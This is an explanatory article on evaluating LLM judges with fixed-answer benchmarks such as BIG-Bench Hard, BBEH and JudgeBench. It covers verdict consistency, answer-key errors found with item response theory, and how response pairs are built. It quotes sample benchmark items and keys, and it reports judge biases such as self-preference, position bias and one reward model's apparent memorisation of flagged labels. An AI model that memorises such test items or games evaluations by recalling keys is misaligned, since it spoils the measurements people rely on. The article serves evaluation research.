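# Testing language-model judges with reasoning questions that have fixed answers

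## What a language-model judge is and why it is tested on questions with known answers

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate responses, usually ones written by another language model. It receives a question with one or more responses and returns a verdict, which can be a choice of the best response, a grade, or the word "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to rank models, to train new models, and to pick the best of several responses to show a user.

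Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer for a simple program to check a response against. People can compare the responses, but the researchers call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". A judge model works fast and can write an explanation with its verdict. But it is also a language model and makes the same kinds of mistakes as the models it grades, so someone has to measure how far its verdicts can be trusted.

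### Three forms of judgment

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate responses and returns a result R. The forms of judgment differ mainly in how many responses the judge takes.

In pairwise judgment, the judge compares two responses. Zheng and colleagues prompt it to explain its comparison briefly and finish with a letter for the better response or for a tie, in a fixed format that a script can read. The judge can also choose among more than two responses. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, show it five responses labelled A to E and ask for the letter of the strongest. In pointwise judgment, the judge sees one response and either grades it, often from 1 to 10, or calls it correct or incorrect.

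In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For example, six models answering 80 questions give 1,200 pairs to compare but only 480 responses to grade. Pointwise grading therefore requires fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences, and that absolute grades may change more than comparisons do when someone replaces the judge model. In any of the three forms, the judge's prompt can also include a reference answer, which is the target answer to the question.

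### A verdict is one draw from a distribution

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a single trial as a stochastic mapping that produces a verdict from the question, the responses, the wording of the judge's prompt and the settings. The settings include the choice of model and the order of the responses. "Stochastic" means that the same inputs can give different verdicts.

A judge's verdict can vary between runs because a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token. The probability of drawing token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, A and B are the only possible tokens, and A's score is higher by exactly 1. The judge writes A in 73% of runs at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and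 62% at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of writing A approaches 100%.

A single verdict therefore loses information, since a judge that leans 55 to 45 and a judge that leans 95 to 5 will both usually write A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the usual practice of taking the most probable verdict with averaging over the whole distribution, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The paper also found that the distribution narrows when the judge writes out its reasoning first. A narrower distribution does not necessarily mean that another run would give the same verdict, because the verdict is based on one sampled line of argument and another run might sample a different one.

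*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, includes a small check of how temperature affects a judge's scores. The judge scored 30 prompt-and-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Temperature hardly affected the ranking of the items, as the judge's mean scores correlated at about 0.88 with the intended levels at all three temperatures. But the items came from only three widely spaced levels, which made the ranking easy to preserve.

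Many testers set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation. Some variation remains, as the 0.07 shows, and Yagubyan names batching and floating-point arithmetic on the provider's computers among the possible causes. Testers also can't control the temperature of some newer models. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that allows only the default value of 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the parameter.

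The last weakness of such settings is one of principle. The tester sees the same output again and again and learns nothing about the others the model might have given, a problem Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call "fixed randomness". Strictly speaking, nothing is random at temperature zero, because the judge picks the most probable token at each step. Their point still holds, because one fixed output doesn't show how probable the alternatives were, and picking the most probable token at each step of a long piece of reasoning may not lead to the verdict that most runs would reach. Testers therefore use replications, which are several runs of the same judge on exactly the same input.

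### Consistency and correctness

Consistency is a judge's agreement with itself, either across replications or across changes that should make no difference, such as swapping the order of two responses. A verdict is correct if it agrees with what the answer key implies. The answer key is the set of target answers that comes with a benchmark, and testers treat it as the truth when they score verdicts.

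An invented example shows how the two can differ. The question is: "Ines tells the truth. Omar says Ines lies. Petra says Omar lies. Ravi says Petra lies. Does Ravi tell the truth?" The answer in the key is "No".

In response A, Omar must be lying, so Petra is truthful, Ravi is a liar, and the answer is "No". Response B also starts with Omar lying, but its next step is that Petra must be lying too because she accuses somebody, just as Omar did. That would make Ravi truthful, so the answer in response B is "Yes". The right verdict is A. Four judges each receive the same prompt five times.

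| Judge | Verdicts in five runs | Pairs of runs that agree | Correct verdicts | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | A A A A A | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | consistent, correct |
| L | B B B B B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | consistent, wrong |
| M | A A B A A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 | inconsistent, mostly correct |
| N | B B A B B | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 | inconsistent, mostly wrong |

The column of agreeing pairs is computed without an answer key, so it cannot distinguish K from L or M from N. If a judge picks the right one of two responses with probability c, two runs agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 0.68 whether c is 0.8 or 0.2. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a judge is right, although a judge that is always right must be consistent. A tester who ran each judge only once and happened to get the third run would see M pick the wrong response and N the right one.

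A judge that always picks the first response will give the same verdict on every run if the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that high agreement across repeated runs often masks severe position bias of this kind. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the judge's prompt, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 77.5% of cases after the two responses were swapped, up from 65.0%. They still left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because of the extra cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

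Careful studies report the correctness and stability of verdicts separately. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), for instance, assesses correctness with the F₁ score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, and stability over repeated runs with percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa.

### BIG-Bench Hard

The question about Ines, Omar and the others imitates Web of Lies, a task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Suzgun and colleagues assembled BBH in 2022 from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks to which 450 authors had contributed. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), they excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters for comparison, or a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded tasks on which the best reported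 model already beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

Suzgun and colleagues randomly selected up to 250 questions from each BBH task, for a total of 6,511 (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Some papers that use BBH, including *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), list 27 tasks for the same 6,511 questions because two of the tasks come in three sizes and these papers count each size separately.

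A program can score the answers without anyone's opinion. It compares the model's final answer with the string in the key for exact match, or compares letters for multiple choice. For example, one question from the Boolean Expressions task asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )", and the key has "False". A Logical Deduction question describes a tournament in which Eve finished above Amy and Eli below Amy, and offers three statements about who came last. The key has the letter of the statement that names Eli.

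In a few of the tasks, the correct answer depends on a human view. The task in Snarks is to pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair, and in Causal Judgement it is to answer as a typical person would. In one Causal Judgement example, a man sets out to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips, and the stray bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The question is whether he shot the neighbour intentionally. The answer key has "No", though a thoughtful judge could disagree. Even so, the key gives a single answer to each question like this.

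*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) attributes BBH's success partly to this easy checking, along with its difficulty at the time and the wide range of skills it covers. It also criticizes BBH because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five. The two-answer tasks are convenient for testing judges because when two responses disagree, exactly one is right. But a response with faulty reasoning will still reach the right answer about half the time, and comparing it with the answer key won't reveal the fault. The best models now score above 90% on BBH, so Kazemi and colleagues wrote a harder replacement for every task. High scores also make BBH less useful for testing judges, because the test needs wrong responses for the judge to reject and strong models produce few of them.

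### MT-Bench, the alternative

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper that named the LLM judge, compares a judge's verdicts with human preferences instead of known answers. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Some of the mathematics questions have a right answer, but most questions in the set are open-ended. The human preferences come from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of responses.

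With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge can stand in for human raters, which seems fair as a claim about predicting preferences. But because the voters did not always agree with each other, their votes cannot show whether the judge or the voter was wrong when the two differ. When voters were shown GPT-4's reasoning in cases where they had chosen differently, they found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time.

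### The case for fixed answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for replacing preferences with an answer key in *JudgeBench*, a benchmark of response pairs in which exactly one response is right. They argue that agreement with human raters is a sensible target only as long as the raters do not make mistakes. That holds for simple questions, but they describe tasks such as checking code or an intricate proof as "far too difficult for crowdsourced human annotators to evaluate under time constraints". A judge that is more accurate than the raters on such tasks would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

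Using questions with known answers also saves money and time. Human judgment is "costly and time-consuming to collect at scale", but an existing benchmark already has an answer key that can be used to score any number of new responses.

Style can also mislead raters. On hard questions, they "may mistakenly favor responses that seem more plausible or are simply longer", and a judge that learns to agree with them learns the same bias. Tan and colleagues propose judging responses first on whether they do what the question asks, then on whether they are correct, and comparing style only between responses that pass on both. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question, and "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" even if the "Barcelona" response is better written.

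The argument is convincing only for questions that have a known answer. People use judges for requests that have no answer key, because a string comparison can grade the others. A fixed-answer test therefore measures a judge on questions where it isn't needed, in the hope that the result also applies where it is. Zheng and colleagues give a reason for caution in their results for the models being graded, where a fixed-answer test barely registered a difference that was large on a test scored by a judge. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations, scored 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and LLaMA-13B scored 47.0. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 out of ten and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

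A fixed-answer test can show when a judge is wrong. The tester first chooses questions and checks that the answer key is reliable. Models then write responses to the questions, some right and some wrong. The judge evaluates the same responses many times, and a statistic measures how consistent its verdicts are; Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychometrics. The repeated runs also show how much taking a majority vote helps. Next, the tester changes details that should not affect the verdict, starting with the order of the responses, and counts how often the verdict changes. The tester then scores the verdicts against the answer key. The judge should also answer the questions on its own, since a wrong verdict may simply mean that it cannot solve the problem. The last and hardest step is to find out whether a judge that does well on logic puzzles also does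 well on open-ended writing, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii.

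## Choosing the questions and checking the answer key

Testers usually take their questions and answer key from an existing benchmark rather than write their own, so their test inherits any mistakes in it. A good source question has one defensible answer that is hard to guess and that a program can check. Models should sometimes get it right and sometimes wrong, and the judge should not have seen it in training. These requirements can conflict, and a question can stop meeting them as models improve.

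### What makes a question usable

In a word problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, James hires a carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs 15 dollars and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, James pays 15 + 30 + 60 = 105 dollars. If each later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = 75 dollars. The answer key gives 75, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that most models choose 105, including all the strongest reasoning models. A judge that prefers the response with 105 loses a mark for a reasonable reading of the question.

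The automatic check can fail to find the final answer in a long response. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) ran five open models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), the harder replacement for BBH. Extraction failed for 4.3% of responses from Llama-3.3 70B (median length about 2,100 characters) and 58.3% of those from GPT-OSS 20B (about 19,300 characters). A failed extraction counts against the model. Some of these responses may never have reached an answer, but if the program misses a right answer, a judge test will penalize the judge for accepting it.

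One question in JudgeBench asks how many pieces result from a cut through two touching triangles. Both responses correctly answer 4, but one ends with "bold 4", echoing the instruction to put the answer in bold. The model that extracted the answers returned "bold", so the benchmark labels that correct response as the wrong one.

The fewer options a question has, the larger the share of a model's right answers that come from guessing. If a model knows the answer with probability p and otherwise picks one of k options at random, it is right with probability p + (1 − p)/k. With p = 0.6, guesses make up a quarter of its right answers when k = 2, but only about 6% when k = 10. BBH tasks have between 2 and 19 possible answers, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Guessing can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because some answers are more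 common than others. On BBEH, *ReSyn* (2026) found that a model with roughly seven billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer for the task.

Adding options to a question makes the answer harder to guess, but an added option can also be correct. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, takes four-option questions from MMLU and extends many of them to ten options. A language model wrote the new options, which were meant to be wrong. One question asks how viruses most commonly kill a cell. The answer in the key is that they make the cell destroy itself, and none of the other original options was a serious alternative. But one of the new options is that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which Land and Bikel consider equally well supported.

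Difficulty matters because the tester needs both right and wrong responses to the same question. If a model is right with probability p, then n attempts include at least one of each with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four attempts, that is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 19% when p is 0.95. A question can also be too hard. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Llama-3.1 8B solved 7.9% of the BBEH questions in a single attempt and 21.0% at least once in eight attempts, which left 79% with no right response.

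### How difficulty expires

When BBH became too easy for the best models, Kazemi and colleagues built BBEH by replacing each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests the same kind of reasoning. Every BBEH task has 200 questions except one, which has 120. The main score is a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/x over the task scores x, with a small adjustment so that it is still defined when a task score is zero. Low task scores pull the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. At launch, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8%. The best reasoning model had a harmonic mean of 44.8% and an ordinary average of 54.2%.

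Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, passed that mark little more than a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) was already publishing results for Gemma 4 on April 6, 2026. In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind reports 74.4% for the 31B model, 53.0% for the 12B model, and 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation. Google DeepMind doesn't say which average it used, but 19.3% is close to Gemma 3 27B's ordinary average of 18.8% in the original BBEH results and far from its harmonic mean of 4.9%. The 74.4% is therefore almost certainly an ordinary average and should be compared with 54.2%. Larger models have probably scored well above 74.4% since.

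How difficult a question is depends on the model answering it. BBEH is nearly useless for collecting right responses from a seven-billion-parameter model, and it may soon be a poor source of wrong responses from the best models. Testers can keep using an old benchmark by having weaker models write the responses, but those models' mistakes may be easier for a judge to spot.

### Finding errors in the key

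Answer keys are harder to check when the questions are harder. In one JudgeBench question, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the task is to find the length of the prey's path along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The prey lands at x = 90, and the integral of √(1 + 4x²/2025) from 0 to 90 is about 209.1 metres. The original problem had this answer, but MMLU-Pro changed the key to 198.7 when it turned the problem into a question with ten options. JudgeBench has the same error. Its "right" response gives 198.7 and its "wrong" one gives 202.7, so a judge that does the calculation will find that both are incorrect but still have to choose one.

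Land and Bikel searched for such errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total, using answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four of the benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test judges and reward models, which score responses, often for use in training. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They reasoned that stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker models do, so a key is suspect if stronger models match it less often.

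Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, makes this precise. In the four-parameter version, the probability that model m matches the key on item i is

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and the discrimination aᵢ sets how steep the curve is there. The floor cᵢ is the probability for a very weak model, which is often close to the guessing rate, and the ceiling dᵢ is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

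For an item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.5 and a ceiling of d = 1, a weak model (θ = −1) matches the key 56% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) matches it 94% of the time. If the ceiling is d = 0 instead, the weak model matches the key 44% of the time and the strong one 6%. A low ceiling therefore means that stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones.

Land and Bikel could have ranked items by the fitted value of d, but most values sit at one end of the range: 12,357 of the 19,164 fitted items have a ceiling above 0.999. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, even though the strong models mostly rejected its key. The forced-ceiling test avoids both problems. It fits each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compares how well the two curves explain the answers:

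Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(d = 0) − ℓᵢ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive value flags the item.

Suppose the weak model from the example matches the key and the strong one does not. With d = 1, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.06, and their logarithms average −1.70. With d = 0, the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.94, and the average is −0.44. The difference is 1.26, so the falling curve, with d = 0, fits the answers better. The real test also refits a, b and c for each ceiling. It uses 114 models instead of two, and the differences are much smaller. The hawk question scored 0.252, one of the higher values in JudgeBench.

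Land and Bikel first dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer and 137 on which the most common answer was invalid or tied. Because incorrect answer keys could distort estimates of the models' abilities, they estimated ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then held those estimates fixed while fitting all 19,164 remaining items.

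### How far to trust the flags

The test flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read the arguments of models on both sides of each dispute and class the answer key as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the top 200 flagged items had wrong keys. Of all 874 items, 81% had keys classed as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

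Items are flagged when strong models disagree with the key, and GPT-5.4 is one of those models. Removing it from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking, but it may still make the same mistakes as the others. The researchers also read every item outside GPQA with a score above 0.05. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes called a key correct when "subjective" was the better description.

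Flag rates vary widely with the way the key was made:

| Items | Source of the key | Fitted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | LiveBench | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| JudgeBench, math | LiveBench | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| JudgeBench, coding | LiveCodeBench unit tests | 37 | 1 (3%) |
| GPQA Diamond | experts | 165 | 6 (4%) |
| GSM8K and MATH, multiple choice | original answers | 6,157 | 26 (0.4%) |
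| RM-Bench, hard chat pairs | errors planted in the rejected response | 349 | 112 (32%) |

Each hard chat pair in RM-Bench contains a very short preferred response and a detailed rejected one with a planted error. Sometimes the short response is useless. For example, when the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the preferred response only restates the task, while the rejected one has working code. The low error rates for GSM8K and MATH support the case for fixed answers, although even these sets contain obvious mistakes. In one question, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, which makes 240 apples in 30 days, but the answer key has 150 and 240 is not among the options.

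The test flagged 21 of JudgeBench's 241 items, or 8.7%. This is not the share of wrong keys, because Land and Bikel class several of the flagged items as subjective, including the virus question and one that asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is undefined in the real numbers and imaginary in the complex ones. The test can also flag a correct key. It flagged six items in GPQA, whose expert-written keys Land and Bikel assume are correct, apparently because weak models guessed while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

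The original JudgeBench has 350 pairs with responses from GPT-4o, but Land and Bikel start from 249 and don't explain why the other 101 are missing. Their filters remove only eight of the 249. Their percentages may not hold for all 350 pairs.

A tester with only a few models can use a simpler method, ranking items by how many of the best models reject the key. With the ten best models, this gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, not far below 95%. With a panel of seven models, the simple count did better on the top 100, at 75% against 71%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for caution about item response theory. Standard fitting methods assume many test-takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities often form clusters. Both methods produce a list for someone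 to read. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* likewise uses its own statistical flags to send possibly invalid questions to experts.

### A human audit of the same benchmark

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6. In a subset of 990 items from three benchmarks, including all 350 JudgeBench pairs, at least one judge disagreed with the answer key on 163 items. One team member reviewed those items and 20 controls without seeing the key or the verdicts.

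On JudgeBench the reviewer mostly upheld the key. Both judges missed 15 items, and the reviewer sided with them on only one. The judges disagreed on another 69, where the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and with neither on 11. Some doubt about the key remains, because the judges' overall scores imply that JEV matched it on nine of the 69, and the reviewer did not confirm the key's answer on at least eight of those nine.

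JudgeBench therefore probably has fewer wrong keys than the 8.7% of items flagged, but more than the handful the audit confirmed, because the audit could not find them all. Apart from the 20 controls, the reviewer saw no items on which both judges matched the key, and two judges can match a wrong key. In the hawk question, for instance, a judge might pick 198.7 because it has to pick something. A single reviewer may also be unable to settle some of the hard questions, and this one left 11 items undecided.

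The same review went very differently for HaluEval, where a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Both judges disagreed with the original labels on 26 of the 240 answers in the subset, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels. With the original labels, JEV had 30 errors and GPT-6 had 32. After correction, JEV had 10 and GPT-6 had 4, so the label errors had put the weaker judge ahead.

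### The ceiling on a judge's score

Suppose that a share e of the keys in a pairwise test are wrong, and that a judge picks the truly better response with probability a whether or not the key is wrong. It earns a mark when it is right and the key is right, or when both are wrong, so its expected score is

s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.08, the score is s = 0.874 + 0.004 = 0.878. A perfect judge would score 1 − e, or 0.92. Key errors multiply the gap between judges' scores by 1 − 2e. A judge with a = 0.90 would score 0.836, so a true gap of five points would be measured as 4.2 points. A tester who knows e can recover the true accuracy as a = (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

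A score above 1 − e suggests a problem, though not necessarily with the judge. If every JudgeBench flag marked a wrong key and the same error rate applied to all 350 pairs, a perfect judge would score about 91.3%. GPT-6 scored 93.1% in the study by Li and colleagues. Most likely, fewer than 8.7% of the keys are wrong, as the human audit also suggests. Luck could explain some of the difference, since the standard error of a score near 93% on 350 pairs is about 1.4 points.

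Suppose a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong. If e is accurate and luck is an unlikely explanation, a judge that scores above 1 − e must be agreeing with some of the wrong keys. Its score is s = r(1 − e) + ge, where r is its rate of agreement with correct keys and g is its rate of agreement with wrong ones. With e = 0.08, a judge that scores 0.95 must have g of at least 0.375, even if it agrees with every correct key. The judge may share a bias with whatever produced the key, such as a preference for long responses, or it may have learned the key itself.

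### Contamination

A judge that saw a question and its answer in training can pick the matching response without following any of the reasoning. If the answer key is correct, this judge is marked right, just like one that worked out the answer. Questions with wrong keys are better for telling the two apart, because a judge that works out the answer should tend to disagree with the key.

Land and Bikel found one reward model that stood out in this way. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. The peers' figure is low partly because the test flags items on which strong models reject the label, but that doesn't explain why one reward model of the same general kind agreed so much more often. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the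 same sources, so its training data may have accidentally included the labels.

The 78% does not prove this, because other explanations would lead to the same answers. The developers may have chosen among versions of the model by their benchmark scores, or used synthetic training data that earlier benchmark releases had shaped. The model could also have learned the same shortcuts that produced the bad labels. Searching the training data for the flagged items would be a direct test, but Skywork has not released the data for this version.

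Testers can avoid some of the problem by writing new questions. For a task such as Boolean Expressions, a program can generate as many questions as needed and compute the answers, which also removes most errors in the answer key. A program can't do this for questions about viruses or public relations, because a person has to decide the right answer.

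## Producing the responses that the judge has to tell apart

When a judge picks one of two responses, testers can use the answer key to check the pick only if exactly one response reaches the correct answer. Testers therefore have to decide who writes the responses and which ones the judge sees, and these decisions can change which judge scores highest.

### When the key fixes the right verdict

Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the answer key gives 102. One response adds 60 and 42 to get 102. Another miscalculates 10 × 6 as 62 and 7 × 6 as 40, but the errors cancel and it also gets 102. A judge could reasonably prefer the sound calculation or the clearer response, but the key can't be used to check either preference because both answers match it.

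The answer key also doesn't show which response is better when both are wrong. If the problem calls for adding 60 and 42, a response that does so but gets 112 is closer to a solution than one that adds 17 and 6 and gets 23. "Best" could mean the response with the smaller mistake, but a user who needs the answer might find neither useful.

The answer key determines the correct verdict when a judge compares one right response with one wrong one. If two of five responses are right, the key rules out the other three but doesn't determine which of the two is better. Even in a pair, the key covers only the final answer, so a judge is marked wrong for preferring a good derivation with a slip in the last line to a lucky guess.

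Schroeder and Wood-Doughty did not select for sets that mixed right and wrong responses. The median number of right responses out of five was 0 on BBH and 5 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, so the answer key could not identify a best response for at least half of the questions from each benchmark. They assume that a single best response still exists because each response contains reasoning. That may be true, and they could still measure the judges' consistency, but they could not use the answer key to check whether the judges found the best response.

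When a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, few sets of its responses contain both correct and incorrect answers, so a tester who needs such sets has to select them.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues started from questions that already had an answer key and an automatic checker. They took 100 questions in each of 14 disciplines from MMLU-Pro. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, supplied competition mathematics and reasoning puzzles, some of them from BBH. The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from programming contests.

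GPT-4o then wrote several responses to each question, and the benchmark's own checker graded them. For MMLU-Pro, the checker searches the response for the chosen option. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o had answered it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Only 347 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions met this condition.

This filter selects questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, and some of those probably have a wrong answer key or two defensible readings. If a model's attempts are split between the two readings of the carriage problem, it will produce both 75 and 105, and the question will pass the filter. This may be one reason why Land and Bikel flagged so many of JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

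Some responses failed the automatic check only because of their format. Using such a response as the "wrong" half of a pair would leave the judge choosing between two correct solutions. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract each answer and grade it regardless of format, and they dropped responses on which the model and the checker disagreed. They read through the disagreements and found that format errors were the cause. The response ending in "bold 4" still got through the filter.

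To balance the disciplines, they randomly selected 11 MMLU-Pro pairs from each. They later repeated the whole procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses, which gave a second, smaller set.

| Category | Source | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
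| Total | | 350 | 270 |

A set of 350 pairs is small, so Tan and colleagues also expanded the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770. Six judges stayed in the same order, although some of their scores moved by about four points. The original set therefore seems large enough to rank judges whose scores are far apart, but not to separate two that differ by a couple of points.

### Why one model writes both responses

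Tan and colleagues give three reasons not to collect responses from many models and pair a right one with a wrong one, though this would be simpler. A weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could learn that the tidier response is usually right and choose it without checking any reasoning. And judges tend to favour responses they wrote themselves, which would help a judge whenever its own response was the right one.

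If GPT-4o writes both responses, the judge can't choose between them by recognising the author. Length doesn't help much either, because the right responses average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561. Individual pairs can still differ in length, but a judge that always picks the longer response should be right only about half the time.

Using GPT-4o to write the responses biases the test against GPT-4o as a judge. The pairs come from questions that GPT-4o cannot answer reliably, and the wrong responses contain mistakes that it makes itself. Another model may find some of the same questions easy. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it affects only GPT-4o and that the comparison between other judges is fair.

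They tested the bias with the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Claude therefore led GPT-4o by nearly eight points on GPT-4o's pairs but trailed it by about nine on its own.

GPT-4o should have gained from no longer judging its own mistakes, but its score fell slightly. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude's pairs are harder in general. GPT-4o's drop of 2.7 points is weak evidence for this, because the standard error of the difference is about four points. Better evidence comes from He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, who ran four newer judges on both sets. None of the four had written either set, and with direct scoring from 1 to 10 all four did worse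 on Claude's pairs:

| Judge | GPT-4o pairs | Claude pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.7% | 67.4% | 4.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 71.1% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.1% | 79.6% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 88.6% | 85.8% | 2.8 |

Part of each drop comes from the mix of subjects rather than the writing. Knowledge questions were the hardest category for all four judges on the GPT-4o pairs, and they make up 57% of Claude's pairs but 44% of GPT-4o's. Reweighting the GPT-4o results to match Claude's mix removes a third or more of each drop, leaving between 1.6 and 5.5 points.

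Claude's own score dropped by 19.5 points. The mix of subjects explains almost none of this, because Claude had scored about the same in all four categories. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different prompts, but most of the drop must come from judging pairs selected for Claude's own mistakes. A tester should therefore leave the model that wrote the responses out of the ranking, or at least report its score separately.

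### Stronger writers make mistakes that are harder to catch

The strength of the writer also affects judges that did not write the responses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models, each serving as both writer and judge. Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The judges then saw eight of those attempts one at a time, four right and four wrong where possible, and called each one correct or incorrect.

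Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger writer. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every writer produced at least one wrong solution. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, in mathematics and in the two other subject areas. Judges also accepted right solutions more often when the writer was strong, but only slightly.

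Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. A weak model may contradict itself from one line to the next, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, found fewer in those written by stronger models.

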